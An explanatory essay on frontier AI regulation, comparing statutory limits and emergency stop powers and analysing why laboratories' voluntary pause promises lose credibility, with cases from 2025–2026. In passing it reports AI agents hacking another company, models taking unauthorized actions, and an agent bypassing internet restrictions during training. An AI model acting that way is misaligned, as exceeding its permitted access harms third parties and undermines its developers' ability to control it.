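# Binding AI limits and emergency powers: credibility against crisis response

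## Fixed limits and emergency powers in frontier AI law

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few large developers make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several legislatures have passed laws about the catastrophes these models might cause. California's statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, covers the risk that a frontier model contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control.

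A legislature can address a risk from frontier AI in advance by prohibiting certain conduct by developers, and it can also give officials authority to act when something goes wrong. The two approaches can conflict. If officials can set a rule aside in a crisis, companies may expect them to do so whenever the rule becomes burdensome, but a rule that nobody can set aside may do harm in a situation its drafters did not foresee.

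A *fixed limit* is a rule that a legislature writes into statute in advance and that forbids or delays some AI development or deployment unless the developer meets stated conditions. An *emergency power* is legal authority to act immediately in a crisis, outside the ordinary procedure. Officials can use it to issue a *stop order*, which restricts, suspends or shuts down an AI system or its development, or to grant a *waiver*, which suspends or loosens a fixed limit. For example, if a statute forbade companies to train very large models without an outside safety audit, letting one company skip the audit because of a war would be a waiver, while making the company switch off a model that had passed its audit would be a stop order. Laws often add a *trigger*, which is the event or finding required before a limit applies or before officials may use an emergency power.

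### The stages at which a rule can apply

A developer first trains a model, using a long computation to adjust its *weights*, the numbers that help determine how it turns an input into an output. The finished weights are in effect the model, since anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. Lawmakers who want to regulate a model at this stage tend to use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run. An effective ban on training prevents the model from existing, so nobody has to recall it later.

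The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model before any release or without one. Outsiders may not know the model exists, so officials can hardly order a halt unless the company has to tell them about it. California's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger the duty to publish a report at deployment. Instead, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

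Developers usually release commercial models through a hosted service. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore cut off one customer, a whole country, or everyone. Withdrawal ends further use through the service but doesn't undo harm that has already happened.

Publishing a model's weights, unlike hosting the model, gives other people the file. They can copy it, alter it (including by training away its safeguards) and run it on their own machines with no connection to the developer. A stop order can make the developer take down its download page, but it cannot remove the copies other people hold, and those people may be unknown or abroad. A rule about published weights therefore has to take effect before publication. Rules about theft likewise have to take effect before the weights are stolen,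 because a developer can no longer withdraw a hosted model once its weights have leaked. California's definition of "deploy" covers both hosted access and publication, and the same disclosure duties apply to each, although only hosted access is reversible.

### Whom the law binds, and what the crisis calls for

Some emergencies call for more control over AI, and people usually discuss emergencies as if all of them did. Others are said to call for less, as when officials argue that a country under attack needs a stronger model than its own law permits. Whether a rule helps or hinders the response depends on which kind of emergency it is and on whether the rule restricts developers or the government. The table gives one case for each of the four combinations, none of which is law.

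| | The crisis is said to require stopping a system | The crisis is said to require loosening a limit |
|---|---|---|
| **The law binds the developer** | AI Kill Switch Act (a bill): developers must keep a working means of shutdown. The rule helps a stop order. | Ban on superintelligence (an announced bill): developers may not build the system that officials now want. The rule hinders a waiver. |
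| **The law binds the government** | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (rejected in 2025): states could not use AI laws of their own to intervene. The rule hinders a stop order. | FRONTIER Act, section 9(b), as introduced (a bill): states could not add new audit duties. The rule leaves less to waive. |

Both cases in the top row come from the burst of federal proposals in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes both bills. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the kill-switch bill in July. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban the development and deployment of "artificial superintelligence", which they define in part as systems that can match or exceed human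 cognitive performance.

Suppose Congress had passed the Sanders and Casar ban on building superintelligence, and a weaker, legal model started attacking hospital networks. The ban would not prevent an official from ordering that model offline, though the official would need legal authority from another source. Now suppose that a rival state seemed close to fielding a superintelligent system and the president wanted an American one for defence. The ban would prohibit building it, and unless the statute contained a waiver clause, the president would have to go back to Congress.

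By contrast, a law that restricts when officials may intervene makes it harder to tighten controls in an emergency than to loosen them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Had the moratorium survived, a governor could not have used a state AI law to suspend a dangerous model, though federal officials could still have used whatever powers they had. A governor who wanted developers to move faster would have had no enforceable state AI limit to lift. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, makes much the same complaint about a proposed federal act that would bar state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption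 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

A single statute can bind both AI developers and the government. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would impose audit duties on developers and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That wording also limits the secretary, who could not use the power against a danger that was serious but not imminent.

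An event also does not by itself determine the right response. After a cyberattack by AI agents, one official may want the model involved shut down while another wants defenders to have a stronger one within days, and both may be right if they are talking about different models.

### The law in December 2026

Nothing now in force in the United States comes close to a ban on training. What exists is mostly disclosure.

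| Instrument | Status | Fixed limit | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None; developers must follow their own published frameworks | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Only a ban on operating without a filed disclosure statement | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Only a similar filing rule | No |
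| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In application since August 2025 | No ban on training at a given scale | Yes, through the European Commission |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | None; participation is voluntary | No |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It places its heavier duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train models above the compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

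A company's duty to comply with its own framework is the closest SB 53 comes to a limit. If the framework rules out releasing a model with certain capabilities and the company releases one anyway, the attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework and can change it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews incident reports and may pass them on, but SB 53 does not authorize it to order a shutdown. The only injunctions the act provides for protect whistleblowers, though powers under other laws remain available.

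*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench bad policy, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can use. That is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, but it leaves open who acts if the evidence comes in the form of an emergency.

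Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that the draft imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature then amended it to align with California's SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amended text from the New York State Senate is still stricter than California's law in places: developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and the maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million rather than $1 million.

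New York's law also says that no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This is a fixed limit in form, and it applies as early as the training stage. But its conditions are largely clerical. The developer has to disclose its names and addresses, its main owners and some contact details, and the section includes no safety test. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid assessment. A full year of daily fines would come to $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

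Illinois copied the filing rule and added an annual audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act's framework requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A bad audit would thus become public and reach the attorney general, who can seek fines. The firm's account of the act's enforcement provisions includes no power to suspend a model.

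In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws, as rules under which developers assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. That is a fair description of the routine duties for general-purpose models, but the European Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU's 2026 postponement concerns a different part of the act, the duties for high-risk systems.

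The federal government has so far relied on cooperation. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses this test to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), these provisions may not be read as authorizing any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The order creates no power to stop a model, but it leaves intact agencies' powers under other laws, which matters because a US government order took Anthropic's model Fable 5 offline later the same month.

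Some commentators doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, the blogger thezvi calls it a de facto licensing requirement, arguing that no leading developer could realistically decline. This is a prediction about political pressure, since the order itself sets no penalty for staying out. The same post includes a narrower objection from the policy analyst Dean Ball, that if the threshold is classified, most researchers at a company won't know whether the model they are training falls under the order. That would be a serious defect in a fixed limit, because a limit can only guide people who know what it is.

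The federal government has adopted no binding limit since October. Tam noted in late November, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, that the congressional proposals for audits, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms had yet to become law. The state laws he compares all predate October, and the narrowest, Connecticut's, deals with internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would not preempt stricter state laws, and that she may proceed without Obernolte. California may act sooner than Congress. On 18 November the state published recommendations for further AI safety legislation, which include ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to Varona (2026)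 in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

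## Why promises to slow or stop AI development lose credibility

Little binding law exists, so the decision to slow or stop work on a dangerous model rests mainly with the company building it. Several developers have promised to slow or stop under stated conditions. Economists have a well-known argument for doubting such promises, even when they are sincere.

### Time inconsistency

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this argument about government economic policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is *time inconsistent* if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. People would build elsewhere if they believed the announcement. But they can see that once the houses exist, the government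 will find it better to protect them than to let them flood, so they build anyway and the government pays for the levees. This happens even though the government wants what is good for its citizens and makes the best choice open to it at each point.

In the paper's two-period version, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and the government tries to maximize a measure of welfare, S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂). Because people look ahead, x₁ depends partly on what they expect π₂ to be. A government planning in the first period therefore considers how expectations of π₂ affect x₁, as well as the direct effect π₂ will have later. By the second period x₁ is settled, so the government ignores the effect of expectations and usually chooses a different π₂. The two choices of π₂ agree only if expecting π₂ does not change x₁, or if changes in x₁ do not affect welfare.

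Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow fixed rules, and that changing them should be slow and difficult except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress could legislate rules that take effect only after two years.

### A laboratory that promises to pause

Suppose an AI laboratory promises to pause development if one of its models becomes able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. At first the promise requires no sacrifice, and it may attract cautious staff and customers or persuade legislators to hold off. Later, a model gains that ability. To use invented numbers in arbitrary units, pausing would now set the laboratory back by 8, through lost revenue and a lost lead, while breaking its promise would set it back by 3, through damage to its reputation. The laboratory loses less by breaking its promise, so it does. Its rivals can make the same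 comparison years earlier, so they never believe the promise and don't slow down in response to it.

The laboratory itself may be worse off because nobody can make it keep its promise. Suppose its rivals would slow down if they believed the promise, and that this would be worth 10 to the laboratory. If it had to keep its word, it would gain 10 and lose 8, a net gain of 2. Without enforcement, the rivals carry on and the laboratory gains nothing. It therefore has a selfish reason to want someone to enforce its promise, for instance through legal penalties.

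How much a laboratory loses by pausing also depends on what its rivals do. If it pauses alone, it falls behind, but if its main rival pauses at the same time, it roughly keeps its place. The table uses an assumed loss of 8 for pausing alone and 2 for pausing with the main rival.

| | The rival keeps going | The rival pauses too |
|---|---|---|
| **The laboratory pauses** | −8 | −2 |
| **The laboratory breaks its promise** | −3 | −3 |

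The laboratory now pauses only if it expects its rival to pause. If the rival faces the same costs, both pausing and neither pausing are stable outcomes. Which one happens depends on what each expects of the other, so better information might be enough to get both to pause. Wildeford is more pessimistic in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describing a prisoner's dilemma in which a company gains by cutting corners even when all the others are careful. In the table, pausing would then cost more than 3 whatever the rival did, and trust between the companies would not solve the problem.

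Real companies have some options that the example leaves out. They can rewrite a promise before the trigger arrives, which probably harms them less than breaking it afterwards. They can also break it secretly. If outsiders would notice only half the time, the expected loss from a breach falls from 3 to 1.5. Finally, they can pause briefly or stop only part of their work. Even a laboratory that would never accept a loss of 8 from a pause would find a loss of 1 worth accepting, so a short pause is only weak evidence that a laboratory would make a long one.

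The 3 is the most doubtful number in the example. A company that expects to make many more promises, or whose best researchers would resign over a broken one, might lose far more. Nobody has measured either loss, so the best evidence is what companies have done.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and listed the safeguards each level required. According to Firstpost, the old rule required Anthropic to pause or delay training more advanced models if a model's abilities exceeded the company's safety controls. Anthropic itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

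Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports that Anthropic made the change because the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

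This argument is about the left-hand column of the table, except that Anthropic thinks a lone pause would also harm the public. That makes the case closer to the flood plain, where a well-meaning government abandons its plan for its citizens' sake. Anthropic may be right, but it also had rivals in 2023 and could have made the same argument then. The original promise was partly a bet that other companies would follow, and Anthropic withdrew it after deciding that the bet had failed.

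thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that nothing in the new version has to happen before Anthropic can release a model. On this reading the company commits itself to caution only while it is in the lead. Otherwise it plans to match its competitors' safety measures where they are strong, unless it makes a considerable effort to do so and fails. A rival trying to predict Anthropic's behaviour would learn from this that it will probably keep up.

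Version 3.0 relies on published plans and reports where the old policy relied on a pause. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its safety roadmap. One entry from April 2026 records that the company had started two ambitious research projects, and another that it had finished an internal report on data retention. The company sets these goals for itself and can drop them. The periodic risk reports have impressed at least one sceptic, however. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August edition, thezvi admits having been wrong to doubt them, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld. Such disclosure makes breaches easier to notice, but Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to much less than the old policy did.

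### Standards that depend on rivals

Even before version 3.0, the pause had an exception in case a competitor was reckless. By 2025 the policy included a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. The company would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

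Other developers have written similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. It says the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones.

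These clauses are arguably honest. They promise restraint in the cases where a company would probably exercise it anyway, so they are less likely to mislead readers than an unconditional pledge. They are also fragile. If several companies tie their standards to one another's, one careless developer can give all of them a reason to relax. The company that wants to relax also decides whether its rival's safeguards are comparable, usually without being able to see them.

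There is little systematic evidence on whether companies keep their voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani's *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their commitments to the Biden administration, using what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored badly, so these figures may understate compliance. None of the commitments was a promise to pause, so the study doesn't show how companies behave when keeping their word is very expensive.

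Wildeford recounts that Google said in 2018 it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then removed that commitment in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. He also argues that voluntary promises carry some weight, because backing out can provoke public anger and government action, and a practice that most companies follow can become the standard courts use to decide whether a company was negligent. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and rates the laboratories' voluntary commitments weakest in institutional design, though these ratings are one analyst's judgement.

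### The pauses of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work, though no law required it. This is the best evidence against the pessimistic argument.

OpenAI paused first, after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. For two weeks it stopped *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on models it was preparing to deploy. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the pause was in line with the company's commitment to intervene when capabilities began to outpace safety, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

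OpenAI's development of its Astra model is the closest case yet of a laboratory meeting its own condition for halting development. OpenAI's April 2025 framework committed it to halt further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it decided that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and it began rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that it restarted the largest run on 28 August. It named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began rolling it out two days later, with the strongest cyber capabilities restricted.

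OpenAI could fairly say that it kept its promise, because the framework required a halt only until the safeguards were ready. A critic could reply that the halt ended just in time for a launch. An outsider can't easily tell who is right, because OpenAI decided whether the safeguards were adequate and was changing the rules while it decided. A company risks little by breaking a promise if the promise is too loose for anyone to show that it was broken.

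The pause had drawbacks for OpenAI, which says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though outsiders can't independently check this. Other pressures may have reduced what it lost by slowing down. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Training models and serving customers compete for chips, so a company that is short of them loses less by training more slowly.

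OpenAI did not wait for its rivals before pausing in August, and the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts that pause with Meta's behaviour. But when Altman discussed a further pause with staff in September, he talked about coordinating it with other laboratories. Siddiqui links this change of tone to resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Altman also wrote, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," in a statement covered by Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

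Anthropic also slowed down over the summer, after its models took unauthorized actions. It paused some training environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, the isolated systems where it tests models. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Suspending feature work has a commercial cost, which makes the slowdown harder to dismiss as a gesture. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

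OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. After an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

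OpenAI shelved a model that was nearly ready to sell, without a matching concession from anyone. That looks more expensive than a two-week pause, but OpenAI might have made the same decision for commercial reasons alone. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product and a legal risk, especially for a company already under scrutiny for its agents' behaviour. It would be harder to stop work on a model that was safe enough to sell but too dangerous to develop further.

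### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and that it is moving more than 100 employees to security, safeguards and alignment, in addition to the dozens already reassigned.

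Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining, and described it as a higher standard that the company had recently set for itself. The pause shows that Anthropic will give up some time, but it is not an example of a laboratory keeping an old promise when the trigger arrived. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of the gap.

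The loss is smaller if competitors are slowing down too. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks OpenAI's safety problems had already set it back by about as much as the delay set back Anthropic, which would put Anthropic near the right-hand column of the table. The delay was not formally conditional on rivals, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed it could not build AI safely. That promise does not depend on rivals, but it has no stated test, and only Anthropic would know when it applied.

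Some people doubt that there was much of a delay. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, as a risk to investors in the filing for its stock market listing. The company listed its shares on 19 November and publicized the delay as a safety measure 11 days later. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of that announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

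The investor filing is some of the better evidence that the delay was real. A company can face legal action for lying to investors in a prospectus, and Tech Trenches concedes for this reason that Anthropic probably did move something. Outside evaluators working inside the company could in principle also check the dates. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's, but thezvi judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this commitment has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the companies also have trade secrets to protect.

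Anthropic was also under political pressure when it made the announcement, with Democrats about to take control of Congress. The delay may still have been sincere, but the pressure limits what one can infer from it. Promises are harder to break under pressure and become easier to break when public attention moves elsewhere, so a pause made at the height of a scandal is a poor guide to what the same company will do in a quieter year.

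Pauses of this length may also be too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, the promise that matters would require a sacrifice many times larger than any a laboratory has accepted so far.

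In comments reproduced by Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, proposes testing Anthropic's intentions by writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether the company publicly supports it. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted was an industry draft that would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models and did little of what the essay recommends. His test follows from the invented example, in which a laboratory that wants others to believe its promise gains by letting someone enforce it. Supporting a weak bill would not prove bad faith, since companies may disagree with the details of a strong bill or think it cannot pass. But support for real penalties would be more informative than another voluntary pause.

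### The White House accord

The most prominent joint promise so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

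A joint promise could help with the problem in the table, because each company has more reason to be careful if it expects the others to be careful too. The external auditors might provide some of the evidence that the others are being careful. But an auditor can only report whether a company follows its controls, so a company with weak controls could still get a good report.

*'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (NDTV Profit, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that quit might lose the president's goodwill, which matters to companies that need federal contracts and permits. How much it matters would depend on the president, who has also spoken against slowing AI down. Under existing consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive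 business practices, so it might be able to pursue a company that claimed to follow the accord while secretly ignoring it. It would have a much harder case against a company that openly announced it was leaving, the way Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause.

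## What a statute adds to a promise, and how statutes give way

If Congress wrote the duties in the White House accord into a statute, a company that broke them would risk a penalty, and somebody outside the company would decide whether it had complied. The company also could not drop the duties by rewriting its own policy, as Anthropic did.

### Penalties and the people who impose them

The laboratory in the invented example breaks its promise because pausing would cost it 8, while breaking the promise would cost it only 3 in lost reputation. Suppose a statute requires the pause, and a laboratory that ignores it has an even chance of paying a fine of F. Its expected loss from carrying on is then 3 + F/2. It pauses only if this loss exceeds 8, so F must exceed 10. The fine has to be larger than the cost of the pause because half the time the laboratory does not pay it.

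More generally, if pausing costs C, the lost reputation is worth R and the chance of paying the fine is p, the fine must exceed (C − R)/p. If regulators punished only one breach in ten, the fine would have to exceed 50. A legislature can't always raise the fine enough, since a company cannot pay more than it owns. Better detection, such as through inspectors or protection for whistleblowers, also raises the expected fine, and it makes the loss of reputation more likely.

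Fines under current law vary widely. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. TechRepublic's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years* gives the top fine under the EU AI Act as €35 million or 7 percent of global turnover, and 7 percent would be $700 million for the same company. Neither law requires a pause in training, so the comparison covers only the size of the fines.

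A company may treat a fine as a price and decide to pay it. A court order is harder to treat that way, because a judge can keep raising the penalty until the company obeys and can jail executives who defy the order.

All this depends on an enforcer the company does not control. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, examines an early case of this problem. The Stuart kings of seventeenth-century England forced wealthy subjects to lend them money and often repaid it late or not at all, and no court could make the kings pay. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and public finance, and kings could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Lenders trusted the Crown with far more money once it was no longer free to cheat them, much as the laboratory in the example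 gains 2 if someone can make it keep its promise.

North and Weingast's further claim, that the new arrangements made borrowing cheaper, is less secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006) that British interest rates stayed high for decades after 1688 and moved mainly with wars.

### How many people must agree to a repeal

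A company can usually change a voluntary policy with a decision by its executives or board. Repealing a federal statute requires the House and Senate to vote for repeal and the president to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Because each of these actors can block a repeal, a statute is more believable than a voluntary policy. They can also block a statute from passing, which is part of the reason Congress has not enacted one on frontier AI.

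Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller's *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994) compares telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. A telephone company that has buried its cables cannot dig them up and leave, so a government can wait until the network exists and then force prices down. Investors who expect this won't build the network. Levy and Spiller concluded that a country can reassure them if it limits the regulator's discretion, makes those limits hard to change, and has courts or other institutions that enforce them. In Jamaica the governing party could easily amend a statute, so a statute offered investors little protection. The government instead used an operating licence that worked like a contract and that the courts would enforce. But officials find such arrangements hard to adapt when technology or costs change.

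The telephone company wanted the rules to last, but an AI developer required to pause usually wants the rule gone, so somebody else must have a reason to defend it. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) describes how such defenders appear as firms reorganize their business around a new statute and compliance work creates groups that depend on it. Dickinson and Frazier regard this as a fault because it keeps bad laws in force, and they would rather leave most AI disputes to the courts. But the same inertia makes a good law more credible. Audit firms that hire staff for the annual audits in Illinois, for example, will have a reason to oppose repeal. So will a developer that has paid for expensive safeguards and does not want to compete with one that hasn't.

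These defenders mostly appear after a law starts to operate. Before then, the companies that expect to bear the costs already know who they are, while the auditors may not have hired anyone. A statute is therefore probably easiest to undo after it passes but before it takes effect.

### Why a legislature cannot guarantee its own laws

A legislature can repeal its predecessors' laws, and it generally cannot stop its successors from repealing its own. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* in 1810, and the British Parliament follows a similar rule. A clause that makes repeal harder does not get around this rule. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court said that Congress remains free to repeal an earlier statute, or to exempt a new one from it, even if the earlier statute requires Congress to do so expressly. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued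 in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002) that legislatures should be allowed to bind their successors, but the courts have not adopted their view.

A constitutional amendment would bind later legislatures, but few AI rules could attract enough support for one. Contracts offer weaker protection. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) concerned savings banks that had taken over failing competitors in return for favourable accounting treatment, which Congress later withdrew. Congress was free to change the law, but the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate the banks. A government could in principle use such contracts to make abandoning an AI limit expensive, though taxpayers would pay.

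Officials can also leave a statute on the books and decline to enforce it. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. On 20 January, President Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, and later extended the reprieve several times. Companies that kept distributing the app still risked huge fines under the statute, so F in the formula was very large, but the president had brought p close to zero.

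State laws have a further weakness, because valid federal law overrides them where the two conflict. Congress can pre-empt state AI rules by statute, but a president can't do so by order alone. Trump's executive order of December 2025 declared a policy of minimal AI regulation and led the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. It also directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of about $21 billion in broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Mondaq said in early 2026 that the order did not itself invalidate any state law, and that companies had to keep complying unless a court intervened. Even so, a company deciding how much to spend on compliance would have had to consider the chance that a court would intervene.

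### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. The duties for *high-risk* systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for AI used in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys. Frontier models fall under a separate chapter, but the high-risk rules are a good test of whether a legislature will keep to a start date that large companies want moved.

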